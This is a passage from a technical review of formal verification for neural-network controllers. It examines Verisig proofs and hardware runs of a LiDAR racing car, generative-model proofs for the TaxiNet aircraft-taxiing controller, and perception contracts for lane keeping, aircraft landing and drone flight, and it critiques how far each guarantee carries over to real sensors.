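The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but it had reflective surfaces. These can deflect a LiDAR ray, and the sensor then gives the reading for empty space, so a wall 1 m away can seem to be 5 m away or more.

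Apart from reflections, the model's geometry was good. When the car stood still, over 90% of the non-reflected rays were within 5 cm of the model's prediction, according to the published version of *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020).

They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is more lenient than requiring it to stay 0.3 m away. In the table below, the two "proof" columns give the size of the pieces for which Verisig succeeded. The 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper differ in these sizes and in one hardware result.

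| Controller | Proof, 2019 | Proof, 2020 | Safe runs of 10, covered | Safe runs of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | none | none | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | none | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | none | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | none | none | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
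| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 (5 in the 2020 version) |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | none (tool crashed) | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

Two verified controllers were safe in only 0 and 2 of their uncovered runs, while DDPG 64 no. 3, which Verisig could not verify in either version, was safe in 8. Adding up the 2019 results gives:

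| | Verified (7 controllers) | Not verified (5 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 64 of 70 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Uncovered | 47 of 70 (67%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Both versions of the paper conclude from the covered runs that the verification result is "strongly correlated" with safe performance. This is wrong in the ordinary sense of "correlated", because the controllers without a proof did just as well. It is reasonable to make the weaker claim that a verified controller is usually safe when the hallway resembles the model. But the theorem rules out any crash, and the verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 covered runs. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults that the covering did not eliminate.

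In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers had a safety rate 9 percentage points higher than the others. That is about one standard error, even if we treat all 120 runs as independent, and ten runs of the same network are not independent. The lead also disappears once we separate the controllers by training algorithm. The TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60, and the verified group did better overall only because it contained more TD3 controllers. Among the TD3 controllers, the verified ones were safe in 45 of 50 runs and the others in 9 of 10. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs and the others in 20 of 40.

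The 2020 results do not support the claim either. Ten controllers now have a proof. In the covered hallway they were safe in 90 of 100 runs, compared with 19 of 20 for the controllers without one. In the uncovered hallway the totals were 64 of 100 and 8 of 20. The gap is larger there, but the group without a proof contains only two DDPG controllers, one safe in 8 runs and the other in none. The DDPG controllers with a proof were safe in 14 of 40 uncovered runs, again slightly worse than those without.

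Verisig is an incomplete verifier, so a controller without a proof may still satisfy the property. Three controllers gained a proof between the two versions, and their reported hardware results stayed the same.

How easily Verisig verified a controller was a better guide to its safety than whether Verisig could verify it at all. In the 2019 version, the five controllers verified in 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 2 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues explain that a network needs smaller pieces when it is less robust to input changes, and such a network presumably also copes badly with missing rays. I would not rely on this pattern much, though, because all five easier controllers were TD3 controllers.

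 In the 2020 version DDPG 64 no. 2 also passed with 0.5 cm pieces, and it was safe in only 2 uncovered runs.

The case against the sensor model is much stronger, because it compares the two hallways and not the controllers. With the same car, networks and layout, there were 11 crashes in 120 covered runs and 44 in 120 uncovered ones (48 in the 2020 version). Ivanov and colleagues could also reproduce the problem in simulation by deleting five random rays near the turn:

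| Controller | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the real uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 24% | 0% |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 51% | 40% |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 75% | 90% |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 83% | 90% |

The simulation overestimated the performance of the bad controllers and underestimated that of the good ones, but it separated the two groups correctly. Ivanov and colleagues knew the fault but could not train a controller that was robust to it. They had already added measurement noise in training, which is standard practice, but a reflected ray can be wrong by metres.

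### Adding reflections to the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to repair the proof by learning where the reflections occur. They divide sensor noise into two types. Benign noise changes slowly from one state of the system to the next, though it may be large. Dim light, for example, alters every pixel of an image, but in much the same way wherever the car is. Adversarial noise, which need not involve an adversary, jumps between nearby states, as when a metal surface reflects a ray at one angle and not at another.

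(Their formal definition of benign noise is looser than this. It requires that for every ε_x > 0 there is some ε_Δ > 0 such that the noise differs by at most ε_Δ between any two states within ε_x of each other. Nothing stops ε_Δ from being huge, so any bounded noise qualifies, including reflections on a LiDAR with a 5 m limit. The proof does not use the definition, so no harm follows.)

The distinction matters because neural networks compute continuous functions. A network that generated whole scans would have to pass through every reading between 1 m and 5 m on its way from a normal ray to a reflected one, and the verifier would have to consider all these unreal readings. Waite and colleagues therefore used a classifier, which makes a yes-or-no decision about each ray. Their method goes as follows:

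1. Take 115 recorded runs from the earlier experiments and estimate where the car was at each moment. The recordings held only LiDAR scans, so this step relies on the original bicycle and LiDAR models.
2. Compare each real ray with the geometric model's prediction, and label it as reflected if the difference exceeds a threshold.
3. Train the classifier to predict these labels from the car's position and the ideal scan. In the model, every ray it flags reads the maximum range.
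4. Train another network, the denoiser, to turn a noisy scan back into an ideal one, and put it in front of the original controller.
5. Verify the whole loop with Verisig.

The classifier used in the proof had five layers of 100 neurons and got all 21 rays right in 87% of scans. A classifier with six layers of 200 neurons did so in 100% of scans, but Waite and colleagues trained several sizes partly to find the largest that Verisig could handle. Verisig's limits therefore probably made the environment model less accurate, although the larger network may have memorised its data. All these figures come from the training data, because they had too few runs to keep some for a test set.

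They also compared the controllers' steering on modelled and real scans. The average error was small, but the largest errors were 30 degrees, the full range from hard left to hard right. At top speed, steering the wrong way for a tenth of a second would put the car about 16 degrees off its heading, in a hallway 1.5 m wide.

In place of a test set, Waite and colleagues simulated the controllers with the noise model and counted crashes. They argue that the test is fair because the simulated cars drift away from the recorded positions. The simulated and real crash rates were fairly close for most controllers, but DDPG 128 no. 2 was safe in 88% of simulated runs and only 40% of real ones, so the simulation badly overstated its safety. The comparison also uses the same hallway and the same runs that trained the noise model, so it is weak evidence about a hallway with different surfaces.

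The new proof covers TD3 64 no. 2 with the denoiser. It shows that from the same 20 cm starting range, the car completes the turn and does not crash before the point in the second hallway where the recorded data end. Verisig needed 8,236 pieces, which took an average of 10,733 seconds each. That is nearly three years of computing if the pieces run one after another, compared with about 90 hours for the same controller in 2019.

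This is an improvement because the proof now includes the kind of fault that caused the crashes. But the proof holds only if reflections occur where the classifier places them, and Waite and colleagues left hardware tests to future work. Their chosen controller, TD3 64 no. 2, would also make such a test less informative because it was already safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs without a denoiser. DDPG 64 no. 1, which crashed every time, would have been a better choice.

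Nobody seems to have published a hardware test of the repaired controller since, and later verification work on this kind of car has stayed in simulation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reuses a DDPG controller and removes three or five rays, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses an idealised 21-ray car. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) drops the modelling of individual reflections and instead bounds the perception error statistically, using 4,000 generated runs.

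People still train controllers in simulation for the physical car, using far more LiDAR rays than a verifier can handle. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one for a car with the full 1,081-ray scan. Its simulator adds Gaussian noise to the LiDAR readings, which mostly produces small random errors around the true distance, not the large error that occurs when a wall vanishes from the scan.

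## An aircraft taxiing by camera, verified against generated images

Geometry gives a formula for what an ideal laser sensor on the racing car would read from any position in the hallway. Nobody has such a formula for a camera on an aircraft, because the image depends on paint, skid marks, light and weather as well as the aircraft's position. A definition of "all images of a runway" would have to separate them from every other possible image.

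Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to generate the images instead. They then proved that an aircraft steering by the generated images stays on the runway. (This is Sydney Katz, who also led the work on collision probabilities.)

### Replacing the camera

In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moves along runway 04 at Grant County International Airport at a constant 5 m/s. A camera on its right wing feeds a small relative of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for guiding aircraft along taxiways. From each image, the network estimates the crosstrack position p (metres from the centreline) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline). A fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle:

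φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The true position and heading then change over each time step Δt as follows, where v is the speed and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Katz and colleagues generated images with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the aircraft's state, here p and θ. The generator has two further inputs, called latent variables, so it can produce different images for the same state. Katz and colleagues meant these variables to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

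The proof went as follows:

1. Take 10,000 simulator images at random states, all from a 200 m stretch that starts about 300 m down the runway. Convert them to grayscale, shrink them to 8 × 16 pixels and adjust each one so that its average brightness is 0.5.
2. Train a convolutional generator on them, then train a simpler network with four layers of 256 ReLUs to copy it, because most verifiers cannot handle the original.
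3. Connect the generator's output to the perception network's input. The joined network has 4 inputs, while the perception network alone has 128.
4. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values can produce, to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.
5. Compute which cells the aircraft could reach next from each cell, and repeat.

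Katz and colleagues proved two properties. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, meaning p stays between −10 and 10 m. This holds from any position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The cells without a proof are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably with no time to turn.

The second property is that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error of at most 10° reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. This does not rule out leaving the runway briefly on the way, because the aircraft can start at the very edge, pointing outwards.

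During training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1. After the first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced images with artefacts near the ends of this range, so they narrowed it to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the pairs of latent values. The change is reasonable if no camera would produce the excluded images, but the choice of 0.8 isn't based on any fact about runways or cameras. It is also uncomfortable to change the input region of a proof after seeing the results.

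### How close the generated images are to real ones

Since the guarantee covers only generated images, Katz and colleagues measured how well these represent the training images. For a training image oᵢ at state sᵢ, they computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator G can produce for that state:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖,

where z is the pair of latent variables. Turning a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The recall at distance r is the fraction of training images for which dᵢ is at most r. This is useful for comparing generators. One candidate had learned to produce only views between the centreline dashes, and it scored clearly worse.

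The recall metric cannot detect what is missing from the training images. A generator could reproduce all 10,000 images perfectly and still lack anything that appears only in rain or on another part of the runway.

A small distance also does not guarantee similar steering, since a few pixels may strongly affect the perception network's output. Strictly speaking, the theorem probably covers almost none of the training images, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. A proof for every image within distance r of a generated one would fix this, and Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise of this kind in future work.

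The solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can't be compared directly with the generator's error, because the tolerance applies to the steering angle and the error is a difference in pixel brightness. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, measured the generator's error on 1,002 of the images and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0407 per pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of about 0.46 in the units of the recall metric. They kept the latent variables at zero, so the nearest generated image would usually be closer. But the generator was trained on these images, which makes its error look smaller than it would on new ones.

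The steering rule allows a rough comparison. Because it multiplies p by 0.74, a difference of 10⁻⁴ in the steering angle corresponds to about 0.14 mm in the estimated position. The generator's error therefore exceeds the tolerance if replacing a real image with a generated one moves the position estimate by more than 0.14 mm. Nobody seems to have published the size of this shift, but the estimates scatter visibly around the true position for both kinds of image, so agreement to a fraction of a millimetre is hard to believe. (The tolerance is not the solver's only source of error, since dividing the states into cells adds much more.)

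### A marking that looks like a centreline

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) searched for failures on the same task using the simulator's own images. They added the distance along the runway to the state and rendered an image at every point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid. They then used the steering command at each point to compute the set of starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. This set is approximate because it depends only on images at grid points, so the method can find failures but cannot prove that none remain.

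In one failure, which began 110 m along the runway in the morning, the perception network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. The aircraft taxied correctly when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at 9 p.m., when the marking was too dark to see. But from a position near the left edge, 190 m along, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning and left it at night, because the network could not detect the centreline.

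Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to find the marking failure. At that rate, a test of 100 random runs has about an even chance of missing it.

The two set-ups share the runway, aircraft, speed and steering rule, but they differ in other ways:

| | Proof by Katz and colleagues | Search by Chakraborty and Bansal |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 8 × 16 pixels, grayscale | 360 × 200 pixels, colour |
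| Perception network | small ReLU network | convolutional network |
| Stretch of runway | 200 m, starting at about 300 m | 100 m to 250 m |

The marking is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. The two stretches do not overlap if both papers measure from the same end of the runway, which neither states. Chakraborty and Bansal refer to Katz and colleagues for the details of training, but the network they describe takes about 1,700 times as many input numbers as Katz and colleagues' network. In an 8 × 16 image, the side marking might disappear or look even more like a centreline, but nobody seems to have tested this.

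The failure is still evidence against relying on the proof elsewhere on the runway. A generator trained on images without side markings is unlikely to produce them for any latent values, so the verifier would not check images that contain them. Reducing the solver's tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to zero would not change this.

Another approach is to watch for failures while the aircraft taxis. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), a detector flags images that are likely to lead TaxiNet off the runway, and a fallback controller then slows the aircraft. But a detector also depends on its training data. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a runway whose yellow lines caused TaxiNet to fail. The detector predicted these failures poorly because no runway in its training data had yellow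 lines.

### Tighter bounds on the same images

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, kept the generator and reduced the two main sources of imprecision in the solver. The original method bounded the steering angle separately from the aircraft's motion, which loosened the bounds, and it rounded the result up to whole cells after every step.

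The first remedy, composition, analyses the networks and the aircraft's motion together, so that each steering angle stays linked to the states that produce it. The second, unrolling, joins two control steps into one larger network and rounds up to whole cells only after the second step. From one starting cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and adding unrolling reduced it to 25. In the region where the aircraft settles, the counts were 661, 383 and 240.

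When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, both new methods succeeded and the original failed. In these cases the property was true of the generated images, and the failed proofs were due to loose bounds. However, the two-step analysis took about 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for composition alone. Cai and colleagues also state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

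The solver's limits also affect how often people assume the controller updates. The original proof assumes it updates the steering once a second, and the aircraft travels 5 m between updates. More frequent updates normally improve control, but they also give the over-approximation more steps in which to grow. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found that a method like the original could verify 90% of cells at one update per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred.

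They then approximated the joined network in each cell by a linear function plus an error margin, which gave 84% for continuous steering. That figure is provisional because the verifiers could not determine whether the margin was large enough for about 80% of the cells.

### Better generators

In the same group's braking benchmark, where a car must stop before an obstacle, solver precision improved while the generated images remained poor. Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the starting cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues used the same generator and 1,043 GPU-hours to decide every cell. They found that 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained unsafe states. They also compared the generator's output with the simulator images it was meant to imitate and measured a structural similarity of 0.449, where 1 is a perfect match. The generator got the average brightness about right but did not reproduce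 the structure of the scene. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in the training scenes, which Cai and colleagues did not publish.

Akinwande and colleagues propose a different generator whose latent variables stand for physical quantities. In a colour version of the braking task, the latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A reader can understand a guarantee over that range and compare the range with the conditions of use, which is hardly possible when the guarantee's condition is "both latent variables lie within ±0.8". The new generator scored 0.823 on colour images, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator. For taxiing, their best model reduced the error per pixel from 0.0407 to 0.0320.

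These are improvements, but the comparison images still come from simulators, and no theorem links the generator to a camera. The solver's limits also still affected which system was tested. For the colour braking task, Akinwande and colleagues verified a convolutional perception network because verifying the original attention-based one took too much computation, although the attention-based network's distance errors were less than half as large.

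Matching real images pixel by pixel may also be the wrong goal for a generator. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared a controller's behavior on real and generated images. In a standard task where a car must climb a hill, switching from a cGAN to a generator without latent variables cut the mean squared image error from 0.0480 to 0.0023, but the difference between the car's path and the real one fell only from 3.52% to 3.05% of the state range. When they also trained the generator so that its images led to the same control actions as real images, the difference fell to 0.07%, even though the image error rose slightly.

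Geng and colleagues did not test taxiing, and their generator produces exactly one image per state. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning make the set of images too large, which loosens the bounds. For taxiing, however, the marking suggests that the set can also be too small, and both problems can occur at once. Extra images that are unrealistic make a true property harder to prove. If real images are missing, the proof does not cover some situations the aircraft will meet. Removing the latent variables helps with the first problem but probably worsens the second.

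### Measuring the network's mistakes instead

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided generating images altogether. They studied Boeing's full TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes 360 × 200 colour images, and replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates. (A perception contract instead sets a firm limit on the error in each state.)

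They divided position into five categories and heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. For heading, the results were:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

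These percentages become the probabilities of each estimate in a simple model of the aircraft and its controller. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the chance that the aircraft moves more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The size of TaxiNet does not affect how much computation this takes, so the method works without shrinking the images or simplifying the network to suit a solver.

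Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops the task after too many rejections in a row. Adding the guard to the model reduced the probability of both kinds of failure.

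The probabilities are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result. They could do this for only four steps within a two-hour limit, and they left out any mistake that never appeared in the data. For example, in the 629 images where the aircraft was far to the right, TaxiNet never placed it left of the centreline, but the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as about 0.5%.

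They also assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that these conditions do not change. The model draws TaxiNet's errors independently at each step, as the collision model did with pilots' responses. But a misleading marking, such as the side marking, can stay in view for several seconds and cause the same mistake at every step, so the computed risk could be much too low.

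## Perception contracts: stating what correct perception means for lane keeping and landing

The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for TaxiNet show how often the network is wrong, but not how large an error the aircraft can tolerate. A perception contract specifies this tolerance as a set of acceptable estimates for each state of the system. The sets are small enough that engineers can prove the system safe as long as every estimate falls inside the set for its state.

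### Why perception is hard to specify

"Detects every pedestrian" is a clear requirement in English, but like Bollig's example of pictures that show a dog, it is hard to define in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a person in a raincoat at dusk and exclude a life-size poster of a person. It would itself be a pedestrian detector, and somebody would have to show that it was correct.

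Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, say it is impossible to characterise formally which images a camera can capture in each true situation. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) says that camera-based controllers are hard to verify partly because safety is difficult to define in terms of images. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, name the lack of meaningful specifications as one of two barriers to assessing such systems.

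One way to define correct perception is to use human judgement as the standard. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that a change to an image should not affect a network's output if it does not affect people's judgement of the image. Experimenters can measure which changes affect people's judgement by showing them blurred or darkened images. But the requirement only compares a changed image with the original, so someone must still label the original correctly. It also does not apply in conditions where people fail too, and does not distinguish mistakes that could cause a crash from harmless ones.

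Engineers can instead start from what the controller needs. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that it is hard to define a lane by pixel brightness, but fairly obvious that a lane-keeping car must stay in its lane to be safe. From that requirement and a model of the car, engineers can work out which perception estimates are good enough.

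### The definition of a perception contract

The clearest definition comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*. (This is Yangge Li. A different Li led the survey of 104 papers on assumptions and guarantees.) Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and perception software produce when the system is in state x and the environment is e, where e covers things like lighting and weather. A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. For a requirement R, a set of states X and a set of environments E, it must meet two conditions:

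- Conformance: o(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in X and every e in E.
- Correctness: if perception may return any value in M(x), the system still satisfies R.

If both conditions hold and the system never leaves X, the real system satisfies R in every environment in E.

Correctness involves only the controller, the motion model and the sets M(x), not images, so ordinary verification tools can often prove it. Conformance involves the camera and the world, and engineers can only test it on samples. In the terms used earlier, correctness is an abstract guarantee, and conformance is one of the assumptions that make it operational.

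A small example shows what a contract looks like. Suppose a car is at a distance y from the lane centre, positive to the left, and perception estimates this distance as ŷ. Each steering correction changes the distance to y − 0.5ŷ, and the car must keep y between −1 and 1. An estimate is acceptable if −1 ≤ y − 0.5ŷ ≤ 1, so M(y) = [2y − 2, 2y + 2]. A stricter requirement is that the car never gets further from the centre, which gives much smaller sets:

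| True distance y | Allowed estimates if the car must stay in the lane | Allowed estimates if it must never get further from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | exactly 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.8 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

The tolerance depends on the state. In the middle of the lane, an error of 2 in either direction is harmless under the first requirement, but at the left edge an estimate only slightly below zero would send the car out of the lane.

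One advantage of a contract over a table of error rates is that the proof doesn't need to assume errors are independent from one image to the next. The proof allows perception to return any sequence of values from the sets M(x), including the same bad value many times in a row.

### Contracts for lane keeping

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and other software estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, d, and its heading relative to the lane, ψ. Ten times a second, the controller sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(0.45d / 2.8), up to a limit.

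Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the states within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of the lane's direction into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear function that predicts the estimate from the true values. This captures any systematic bias.
3. Compute the largest circle around the predicted estimate such that no estimate inside it lets the tracking error grow. The tracking error is the length of the vector (d, ψ).
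4. Confirm the result with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, using the controller's code.
5. Collect at least 300 test images in each cell and count how many estimates fall inside the circle.

Hsieh and colleagues call the fraction in step 5 "precision", but in the terms used here it is a conformance rate. With the finest grid, several cells had rates above 90%. A sample of 300 images gives 90% confidence that a cell's true rate is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

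The rates were lowest in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest, because the requirement was that the tracking error never grow (last column of the table above). When the error is almost zero, only an almost perfect estimate meets this requirement. Hsieh and colleagues then tried a looser requirement, that the error stay below a fixed threshold. This fixed the problem in the middle, but the rates stayed low in the corners of the grid, where the car is in danger of leaving the lane.

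Finer cells also raised the conformance rates, so some of the non-conformance was due to crude shapes and not to bad perception. More computing can reduce this imprecision. Testing only on two-lane roads raised the rates too, but it did so by leaving out environments.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the whole system is safe in the cells above 90%, because the contract probably covers everything perception can do there. This does not follow, because even at a rate of 95%, one estimate in twenty breaks the contract, or about one every two seconds at ten estimates a second. Elsewhere they are more careful and warn that the rate is not a probability of safety unless we know how the sampled conditions relate to the real ones.

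Astorga and colleagues replaced the circles with decision trees, which can describe more complicated sets. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts every safe estimate in the sample, and the optimisation program Gurobi searches for an unsafe estimate that the tree also accepts. If Gurobi finds one, the learning program uses it as a new example and proposes another tree. For speeds between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, this produced contracts for all 40 cells. Every sampled estimate was safe in 30 of the cells, and some were unsafe in the other 10.

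One of these contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. Let y and θ be the true distance and heading. With perfect perception, d = −y and ψ = −θ. The contract then reads:

- If y + θ + d + ψ is at least 0.163, the estimate is acceptable only if this sum is below 0.415 and y + θ − ψ is at least 0.859.
- Otherwise, the estimate is acceptable only if θ + ψ is below 0.132.

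Suppose y = 0.9 and θ = −0.13. The estimate d = −0.8, ψ = 0.13 has a position error of 10 cm and passes. The estimate d = −0.95, ψ = 0.30 has a heading error of about 10° and fails. It should fail because, under the steering rule above, it makes the controller steer left when the car is already left of the centre. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could write such pass-or-fail rules by hand.

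Astorga and colleagues tested the trees on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, using the looser requirement. In the safe cells, the trees agreed with a direct check of the requirement on 99.9% of estimates. In the other cells, they agreed on 80% or 89%, depending on the type of tree. The paper also calls these figures "precision", but they measure how often the trees classify estimates correctly, not how often perception satisfies the contract. A tree that rejects a dangerous estimate counts as correct, even though perception has broken the contract. The trees can therefore be accurate when the car is unsafe. Astorga and colleagues state that this car is unsafe, because when it is near the edge of the road and pointing outwards, perception often fails and the controller drives it off.

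Solver limits also affected the correctness proofs. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returned counterexamples that the tree actually rejected. When it returned only these false counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

In the lane-keeping studies, people fixed the range of environments in advance. Yangge Li and colleagues wanted to find out in which environments a system is safe. Their algorithm, DaRePC (data and requirement guided perception contract), works as follows:

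1. Take all the environments under consideration, and sample pairs of states and environments.
2. Fit a contract to the resulting estimates. Each M(x) is a ball whose centre comes from ordinary regression. Its radius comes from quantile regression, which makes the balls just large enough to hold a chosen share of the samples.
3. Replace perception with the contract and compute an over-approximation of the states the system can reach.
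4. If these states all satisfy the requirement, stop and return the contract. If at some moment they all violate it, return a counterexample.
5. If only some violate it, split the set of starting states, remove the environments in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, and go back to step 2.

Yangge Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends with a contract or a real counterexample. The proof assumes perfect conformance and a system that meets or violates the requirement with some margin. It also assumes that the contract converges to the actual estimates as the set of environments shrinks to a single ideal one.

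In the first test, an aircraft lands using a camera. It starts about 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3°. A neural network finds particular points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the approach. The flight is simulated, but the perception code is the same as in the actual system. The test varies the strength of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units and the angle of the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

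In the second test, a small drone flew through a series of gates in a laboratory, with varying fog and light. Yangge Li and colleagues built the simulator from a neural radiance field, a network that learns to render a real place from any viewpoint.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance rate they aimed for | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
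| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Successful flights in the accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Successful flights in the removed environments | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

For the landing, DaRePC removed many environments with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region with nearly ideal ambient light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14° to 23°), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. Perception worked at the same sun angle when the ambient light was much weaker, because the sun made up for the dimness, a pattern an engineer would probably not have guessed.

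The proof covers a very small set of starting states, with positions in a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, and speeds within 0.01 m/s of 10 m/s. When Yangge Li and colleagues enlarged the box to 30 m long and 40 m high, DaRePC found starting states from which the landing fails, and all 30 simulations from these states violated the requirement.

The conformance rates of 92.4% and 72.4% mostly result from the settings, so they are poor measures of how good perception is. Quantile regression makes the balls large enough to contain whatever share of samples the engineer asks for. Yangge Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% with the drone because its perception system is highly sensitive. A higher target would have meant larger balls and a larger reachable set, and the algorithm would have had to remove more environments to complete the proof.

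(The statistical bound behind these rates also applies to a contract fixed before anyone draws the samples. DaRePC apparently uses the same samples to fit the contract and to measure conformance. With 40,000 samples the difference is probably small.)

The 2025 paper on Lyapunov perception contracts, also from this group, generalises the lane-keeping contracts. A Lyapunov function measures distance from the desired behaviour and falls over time, so these contracts can show both that a system avoids danger and that it settles into that behaviour.

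### Working backwards from an estimate

A contract gives the acceptable estimates for a known state. A machine in operation has only an estimate, not its true state, so it needs the reverse, which is the set of states that could have produced the estimate, M⁻¹(ŷ) = {x : ŷ ∈ M(x)}. In the small example above, an estimate of 1 means the car is somewhere between −0.5 and the left edge of the lane.

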